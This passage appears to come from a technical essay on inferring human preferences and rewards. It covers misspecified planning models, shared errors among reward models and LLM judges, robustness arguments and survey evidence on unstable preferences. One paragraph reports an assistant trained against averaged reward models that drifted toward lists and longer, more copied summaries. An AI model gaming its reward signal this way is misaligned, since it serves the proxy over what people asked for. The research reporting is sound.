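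The softmax rule doesn't prevent this. With $\sigma = 1$, people who look one step ahead compare 1 with 0 and take the snack 73% of the time. Someone who planned fully and thought the meal worthless would take it equally often, so the estimates of $M$ centre on 0. Their standard error is about 0.28 with 100 choices per person and about 0.03 with 10,000. The bias is −3 for the people who value the meal at 3 and −10 for the person who values it at 10, so a researcher couldn't correct every estimate by subtracting the same constant.

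Real people seem to plan only a limited distance ahead. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with a limited planning horizon explained people's choices better than a model with a full horizon. They cite another in which a mixture of planning depths fitted better than any single strategy.

### Can behaviour show how people plan?

Inferring how people plan at the same time as what they want still requires assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot determine both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this, using "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing the same policy. Complete knowledge of what someone does in every situation therefore rules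 out no reward.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one that fits the behavior. One is that the person wants nothing and takes the snack mechanically. Another is that she values every action she takes for its own sake, so she never makes a mistake. A third is that she hates everything she does and always picks what she likes least. Reversing the sign of any reward, and giving the person a planner that reverses it back, adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

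The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that an explanation people would accept has to be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each human bias is.

Their result also applies to human observers. People often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation. Agreement between observers may therefore reflect those assumptions as much as the person they are watching.

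An analyst who assumes a particular planner avoids the theorem, but her answer then depends on that assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from people's behaviour in tasks where the analyst knows the reward. For example, she could offer people a small sum of money now or a larger one two steps later. If they took the smaller sum, she could infer that they don't look ahead when choosing food either, provided they plan the same way for both.

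### Which wrong assumptions matter most

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far an inferred reward can be from the truth when the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong. A wrong scale does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. But if the discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the worst-case STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5.

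The earlier two-state world, where entering B gives a reward of 1, illustrates the problem with discounting. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.89, but the estimator assumes 0.9. The estimator could return her true reward plus shaping with a potential of 0 at A and −200 at B. At 0.9 this shaping has no effect on behaviour, so the inferred reward fits her choices perfectly. At 0.89 the potentials no longer cancel, and each arrival in B incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2, which outweighs the reward of 1. A program that maximised the inferred reward using her real discount factor would therefore avoid B.

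Assumed transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose an estimator assumes that the level crossing closes one morning in five. It could add 250 to the reward for arriving on time by road and subtract 1,000 from the reward for arriving late without changing the road's expected reward. If the crossing really closes one morning in four, the same changes lower the road's expected reward by 62.5.

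These examples need very large rewards. In the two-state world the true values are 0 and 1, while the inferred ones range from −179 to 200, and an estimator that penalises large rewards would not choose them. The theorems describe the worst reward that fits the behaviour, not the one a typical estimator would return. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

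They also prove that nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite rewards under the softmax or any other continuous rule. For example, one person might choose A over B 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. After rescaling, their rewards are opposites, although neither person would lose much by getting the option they like less.

### More hopeful results

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a similar warning. When actions are continuous, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the estimator assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes her probabilities only at the precise actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to arise in practice. Under more natural conditions, they prove that

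$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

$\hat\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, so it is larger when the assumed rule predicts her choices badly. The constant $c$ is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so a better model of human choice should lead to a better inferred reward.

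The theorem requires $c$ to be positive for both the real and the assumed behaviour. The snack example violates this condition because the people's choices don't depend on the meal's value. The theorem also assumes that a single reward fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and their worst cases arise because many rewards fit equally well.

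Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for people who discount the future more than the estimator assumes, but the bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.89, it allows $D$ to reach 10.9. A rule wrong by that much could assign a probability of about 0.00002 to an action the person always takes.

Their simulations were more encouraging. In one, a demonstrator on a grid could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, with a 30% chance of slipping at each move. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, and others were overconfident about not slipping. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally as their behaviour departed further from the assumed rule.

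They then asked 10 people to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position the estimator had to infer. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all 10 people and gradually changed the estimator's model of the pilot from near-optimal flying to this policy. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the model improved, and a small error in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

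This is good evidence that small modelling errors need not be disastrous, but the test was favourable because the reward had only one unknown number and each change moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain. A researcher who corrects one human bias but overlooks another has no guarantee that the correction will do the same. The experiment also shows how estimates can share an error. If everyone falls short of the pad in the same way, an estimator that assumes skilled flying will tend to place the pad too close to the start for all of them.

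### Newer attempts to model imperfect choice

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their objective. With enough data, the inferred reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, provided that some reward close to her own explains her behaviour. In the snack example, people behave as if a meal worth 3 were worth 0, so the guarantee is of little use.

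*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with the probability that they plan only one step ahead. This approach could correct the bias if the data were varied enough, but the snack choices alone are not. A 73% share for the snack is equally consistent with everyone planning only one step ahead, whatever the meal is worth, and with the meal being worthless, however people plan.

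In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Standard methods use one rationality coefficient for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower coefficient for comparisons that cognitive biases probably distorted, so that they count for less. This should help when the data also include unbiased comparisons. But if every choice is between the snack and the delayed meal, lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 changes the estimate of the meal's value from 0 to −1.23, which is further from the truth.

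### Other ways to share an error

Shared bias can come from a missing feature as well as from a wrong planning model. If the model leaves out lateness, every cyclist who avoids the crossing will appear to love the park. A penalty or prior can have a similar effect. For example, if we choose the smallest weights that fit cyclists' choices on today's streets, the park gets the same large weight for the cyclist who hates lateness as for the one who loves the park. Hierarchical models also pull everyone's estimate towards a common mean.

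False beliefs can bias all the estimates if people share them. Suppose every cyclist has a penalty of 2 for being late and believes that the crossing on the road is closed on half of all mornings. They act as if taking the road had an expected penalty of 0.5 × 2 = 1. An estimator that uses the true closure probability of 0.2 will infer a lateness penalty of 1 / 0.2 = 5 for all of them, instead of 2.

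An interface may prevent people from doing what they intend. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who moves a robot arm badly because she doesn't know its controls, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. Everyone who uses the same awkward controls may appear to have the same odd goal. The analyst can also be wrong about the available options. If the park is closed for repairs and the analyst doesn't know, all the cyclists will seem to dislike it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

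Two estimators can share these errors as easily as two people can, and the two methods in the study of pedestrians and drivers may have shared them.

### Reward models that start from the same language model

A reward model is a neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, usually with the softmax as its choice rule. Developers normally build it from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Reward models built from the same language model can therefore share errors that don't come from the comparisons.

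Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They made five reward models from each, using the same human data, for a total of 25 per task and model size. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied. The largest reward models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same language model agreed more often and scored one another's top choices higher. A researcher who changes only the seed for the final stage of training will therefore underestimate how much the inferred reward depends on chance.

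Averaging several reward models helped in one test with summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five reward models built from the same language model, and to 90% with an average of five built from different language models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human data, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors.

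Averaging did not remove other errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well on the average of five reward models, about half of its answers became lists. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. On a summarization task, training doubled the length of the summaries and the amount they copied from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

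Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that adding reward models cannot remove bias in the method's expected reward. As the number of models $n$ grows, a policy trained on their average approaches the policy that the expected reward would produce, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The starting model can also influence which values a reward model favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared 10 reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. One pair of models came from the same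 developer and was trained on the same preferences, yet the Llama-based model's favourite word was "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was "Love".

When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the gap between Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many comparisons. The human data cannot explain these gaps because they were the same for every model. But the experiment measures only how much the biases of different language models differ, so it would not detect a bias that all three families had learned from similar text.

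In a related finding, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models do, and that the choice of preference data does not explain this.

Models from different companies may not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on questions with known answers. Every pair of models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading AI judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The errors of leading judges and weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07.

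Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth when its members' errors are equally large:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are equivalent to about two independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.42, and to about six if it is 0.07. In one of Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another model's scores. Mistakes in those scores look like errors that all four models share, so the true figure could be higher.

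### Testing for shared assumptions

A researcher can refit everyone's data, changing one assumption at a time and keeping the seeds and all other settings the same. If everyone's estimates move together, the changed assumption is responsible. The table shows what the snack example would give if people always took the snack.

| Assumption about the people | Inferred value of the meal |
|---|---|
| Full planning, discount factor 0.9 | Less than 1.23 |
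| Full planning, discount factor 0.7 | Less than 2.04 |
| Full planning, discount factor 0.5 | Less than 4 |
| One-step planning | Could be anything |

Each row gives the same result for everyone, but the results differ between rows. All four assumptions fit the choices perfectly, so we cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between them. The average change from one version of the estimator to another measures the difference between their biases, but any bias that every version shares cancels out of that difference.

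Changing the task can expose a bias that refitting cannot. If the researcher offers the meal immediately, people following the softmax rule choose it over the snack 88% of the time, and the full-planning estimator estimates its value as 3. With the two-step delay, the same estimator gave 0. If the meal's value has not changed, at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. If a model's answers include both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong. Counting the contradictions that several models share therefore gives a minimum for their shared error, even when nobody knows the right answers. This method misses consistent errors because they produce no contradictions, just as a study in which the meal always arrives after two steps would never reveal the problem.

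Another test is to replace every recorded choice with a random pick from the options available at the time, fit a reward to each simulated person, and measure agreement as before. These simulated people have no preferences, so any agreement beyond chance comes from the method. For example, an analyst who forces the weight on price to be negative will infer that everyone dislikes paying, even if they made every choice by tossing a coin. The equivalent test for a reward model is to pick the preferred answer in each comparison by coin toss.

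Shuffling people's real choices is a less strict test. Shuffling a cyclist's routes among her mornings breaks any link between the routes and the weather, but she still rides through the park 71% of the time. Any agreement about how her routes depend on the weather must therefore come from the method, though agreement about the park may be real.

Neither test will detect a wrong assumption about planning. People who choose at random take the snack half the time, and the full-planning estimator correctly treats them as indifferent. To check the planning assumption, the researcher needs to simulate people who plan in different ways and have different rewards. If two of them look one step ahead and value the meal at 3 and 10, the full-planning estimator will estimate both values at about 0. The same result from two real people would then be no evidence that they value the meal equally.

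## What does agreement say about validity?

Since inferred rewards can agree because of a shared mistake, agreement cannot prove that they are right, but it might still be evidence. When Gleave and colleagues proposed grouping reward models from different methods into clusters, they claimed that "larger clusters are more likely to be correct". Their argument seems to run as follows:

1. Each method is more likely to arrive near the true reward than near any particular wrong one.
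2. The methods err independently, so those that go wrong seldom arrive near the same wrong reward.
3. Methods are therefore more likely to agree on the true reward than on a wrong one, and the more of them agree, the more likely they are to be right.

The first premise fails in the snack example, where an estimator that assumes full planning never finds the meal's real value. Even when the first premise holds, the conclusion depends on the second.

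### What independence is worth

Suppose two methods each infer whether a cyclist cares more about punctuality or about the park. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each method is right 70% of the time. If the methods err independently, they are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If their errors always coincide, the second method adds no information and the probability stays at 70%.

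Most real cases lie in between. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the probability that two methods are both wrong as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 30%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
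|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.26 | 79% |
| 0.36 | 77% |
| 1 | 70% |

The two middle values come from the same paper on probes, which are simple classifiers that label claims true or false from a language model's internal activations. The probes' errors correlated at 0.36 when both models belonged to the same family and at 0.26 when they did not. Mixing families barely reduced the share of false claims that both probes accepted, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families. Accuracy matters more, because if each method is right 90% of the time, an agreed answer is right 95% of the time even when errors correlate at 0.36.

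Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when there are many possible wrong answers. If there were ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent methods that are each right 70% of the time would be right in 98% of the cases where they agree. But some wrong answers are more likely than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models were both wrong on a collection of benchmarks called HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, the two methods would be right in only 90% of the cases where they agree, even if an error by one didn't make an error by the other more likely.

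A larger cluster can even be less likely to be right. Suppose all the methods rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and they all give the same wrong answer if it is. If the assumption is true, each method is independently right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is again 70%. With two possible answers, an answer that two methods agree on has a 74% chance of being right, but one that all ten methods agree on has only a 51% chance, because ten methods with independent errors would all be right only about a quarter of the time. Agreement between exactly nine out of ten would be almost conclusive, since the shared mistake would have affected all ten. Perfect agreement between supposedly different methods is therefore a reason to look for something they share.

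### What philosophers say about robust results

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different models or experiments lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that models with different false assumptions can support a conclusion they share. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that probabilistic independence cannot justify this inference, because models of the same thing are rarely independent in the required sense.

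Harris contrasts such models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all showed 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to be wrong in the same way. The person's weight causes the readings, so it explains why they agree. A model does not reach a conclusion because the conclusion is true, so agreement between models needs some other explanation.

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, replies that the same rule of probability applies to models and to instruments. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two results that support a hypothesis $H$, and let $\bar H$ mean that $H$ is false. Then

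$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \bar H)} = \frac{S(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{S(E_1,E_2\mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid \bar H)}$$

Here $S$ is the probability of getting both results divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so it is 1 if they are independent. In the 70% example, each result is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false. For two independent results, these ratios multiply to 5.4, which gives the 84%. If the results always coincide, $S$ is 1.43 when $H$ is true and 3.33 when it is false. The first ratio is then 1.43 / 3.33 = 0.43, which exactly cancels the second result's contribution.

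The methods therefore do not need to be strictly independent. Their agreement supports a hypothesis most when they would be unlikely to agree if it were false. A shared bias weakens that support because it makes the methods agree whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Inferred rewards resemble Harris's scales in that a person's values influence the choices from which researchers infer them. But five estimators fitted to the same rides with the same choice rule are more like five people reading one scale. Their agreement rules out a misreading, but all five could still be wrong if the ride data or the choice rule is faulty.

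In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen argues that deriving a result without an assumption that seemed necessary should raise confidence that the result depends on the assumptions that remain. Changing one of a reward estimator's assumptions adds little if everyone already expected that assumption to be irrelevant. Even an informative test supports only the link between the remaining assumptions and the result. If an analyst varies the discount factor, always assumes full planning and keeps getting the same reward, she has learned what full planning implies about these choices, but not whether the person plans that way.

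Climate science faces a similar problem. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined several arguments for trusting a prediction on which the models of the time agreed. None of the arguments justified concluding that the prediction was likely to be true, or even becoming significantly more confident in it.

### When one reward has been validated

Another use of clusters requires no assumption about independence. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so for a true reward $R^*$ and two inferred rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

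$$D(R_2,R^*) \le D(R_2,R_1) + D(R_1,R^*)$$

If a researcher has established by other means that $R_1$ is within 0.10 of the truth, then by the triangle inequality any reward within 0.15 of $R_1$ is within 0.25 of the truth, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.875. The same inequality can show that a whole cluster is inaccurate. If $R_1$ is 0.60 from the truth, every reward within 0.15 of it is at least 0.45 from the truth.

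If none of the rewards has been validated, their agreement does not limit how far they can be from the truth. A hundred rewards can be at distance 0 from one another and still be at distance 1, the maximum, from the truth. Disagreement is more informative, because if two estimates of the same reward are 0.30 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is 0.15 or more from the truth.

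Gleave and colleagues suggest validating one reward model with interpretability methods, which examine how a network computes its output, and then using their regret bound to extend some guarantee to the rest of the cluster. That bound is usually too loose to help much, as the two-state world showed. The triangle inequality still limits the distances, as long as they are all computed with the same coverage distribution.

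For human demonstrators, we might validate an inferred reward by using it to predict what the cyclist will do once the bridge opens, or by comparing it with what she later pays for. These standards contain errors too, and an error in the standard looks like an error that all the estimates share. Afrin and Shihab prove that using two standards with unrelated errors solves this problem, because the standards' noise drops out of the covariance between the errors measured against one and the errors measured against the other. They recommend standards that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

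### Several values, several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives psychologists a way to study agreement when no measure is known to be right. It describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Methods can be more or less independent, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Fitting the same estimator to the same person's choices on another day is close to the reliability end.

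Every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. In this made-up example, a researcher estimates how much cyclists dislike being late and how much they enjoy the park, once from their rides and once from a choice experiment. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

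| | Lateness, rides | Park, rides | Lateness, survey | Park, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness, rides | (0.85) | | | |
| Park, rides | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Lateness, survey | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Park, survey | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

Estimates of the same weight from the two methods should correlate well above zero, and they do (0.45 and 0.40). These correlations should also exceed those between different weights measured by different methods, and they do (0.15 and 0.12). But they should also exceed those between different weights measured by the same method, and they don't (0.60 and 0.55). One possible reason is scale, because a cyclist who chooses more consistently gets larger estimates for both weights. Campbell and Fiske add that with three or more weights, the pattern of correlations between weights should be similar whichever methods are used.

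They found that real measures often failed these tests. In a 1934 study, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but rated courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. In another study, people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which might have suggested a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to the boss measured by interview and by checklist correlated at −0.10. The checklist's reliability for that attitude was only 0.34, so noise explains some of the disagreement.

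Retests of inferred rewards rarely include a second method. The motivation study is an exception. Its estimates of how much people dislike effort were moderately stable within each task but nearly unrelated between tasks, so they fail even the first requirement for validity, that different methods agree.

### Stable measures of risk preference that disagree

The largest body of evidence on this question concerns how willing people are to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks. Others ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking, and the rest are tasks in which people choose between options such as lotteries.

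| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different types correlated at only about 0.1 or less. Noise limits how strongly measures can correlate, but these reliabilities would still allow correlations of about 0.6 between self-ratings and reported frequencies, and about 0.39 between self-ratings and tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures.

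Two measures can therefore each give similar results year after year and still rank people differently. Both may still be useful. Someone may smoke heavily and never gamble, and measures did correlate more strongly when they covered the same domain, such as health or investment. Reported frequencies also depend on opportunity, since a person without a car cannot drive dangerously. But a researcher who had used only one type of measure could easily have mistaken its stability for evidence that it measured a general preference for risk.

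The higher reliability of self-ratings also does not show that they are more valid than choices. People may describe themselves the same way each time and act differently, much like the participants whose stable reasons for rating AI responses were barely related to the features of those responses. Reliability does not establish validity for choice tasks either. In one popular task, players inflate a simulated balloon, and each pump earns more but risks bursting it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task*, which covers 51,932 participants, reports a retest correlation of 0.54, but groups expected to differ in risk-taking differed by only 0.10 standard deviations.

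### When disagreement counts against an estimate

Disagreement between estimates does not prove that a method is invalid either. If noise causes the disagreement, a single estimate is unreliable, but the average of many may still be close to the truth. If the person's values changed between sessions, both estimates can be right, and an estimator that gave the same answer both times would have been wrong at least once.

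Two methods may measure the same value in the same person at about the same time and still differ by more than noise can explain. If the person had a settled preference, at least one of the methods must be wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in many domains "the preference does not exist before the question", citing decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Later experiments found that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing. On this view, people often assemble an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

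Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two datasets of the kind used to train language models. One was the 2023 survey whose participants Kirk and colleagues later contacted again. In 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt and response were identical. One person scored a routine chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as answers that reflected no preference, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

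Those proportions cannot show how common genuine preferences are, because the researchers classified only answers that had changed a lot. Their labels also depended largely on what was being rated. For example, they counted inconsistent scores for greetings as showing no preference because they saw no basis for having one.

In the other dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it. More consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But random answers would average about 50, so if most of the prompts were harmful, careless raters would look lenient even if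 they had no such bias.

### A weak preference may be enough

The best reply is that a preference can be real without being settled. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a softmax model with $\sigma = 1$ gives A an advantage of 1.1. If she has no preference and answers at random, the estimated advantage should be close to zero. The estimate therefore separates a weak preference from none, and more data will make it more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable. They object that this model does not separate variation due to considerations that matter to the person from variation due to accidents such as wording and order.

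That objection is decisive for data collected in only one way. If a survey always uses the wording "90% survival", respondents may construct the same preference every time, and a retest will then show excellent agreement. If the survey varies the wording and order at random, the analyst can measure their effects and average over them. The average meaningfully summarizes what the person tends to choose, whether or not the preference existed before the survey, though it depends on which wordings the analyst included.

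Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently across sessions and wordings, expressing genuine preferences about different things, so varying the wording would not reveal the difference. To detect it, researchers have to ask people how they understood the question or test whether particular items work differently in different groups.

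An AI system may also help create the preferences it seems to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences through interaction, a system becomes part of the process that produces the signals it learns from. For example, a navigation program might infer in March that a cyclist loves the park and send her that way every day. By April she may have grown fond of it, so the new estimate would match the old one even if the first was wrong. To detect this, a researcher could have the program assign some cyclists random routes and check whether their March and April estimates agree as closely as those of the other cyclists.
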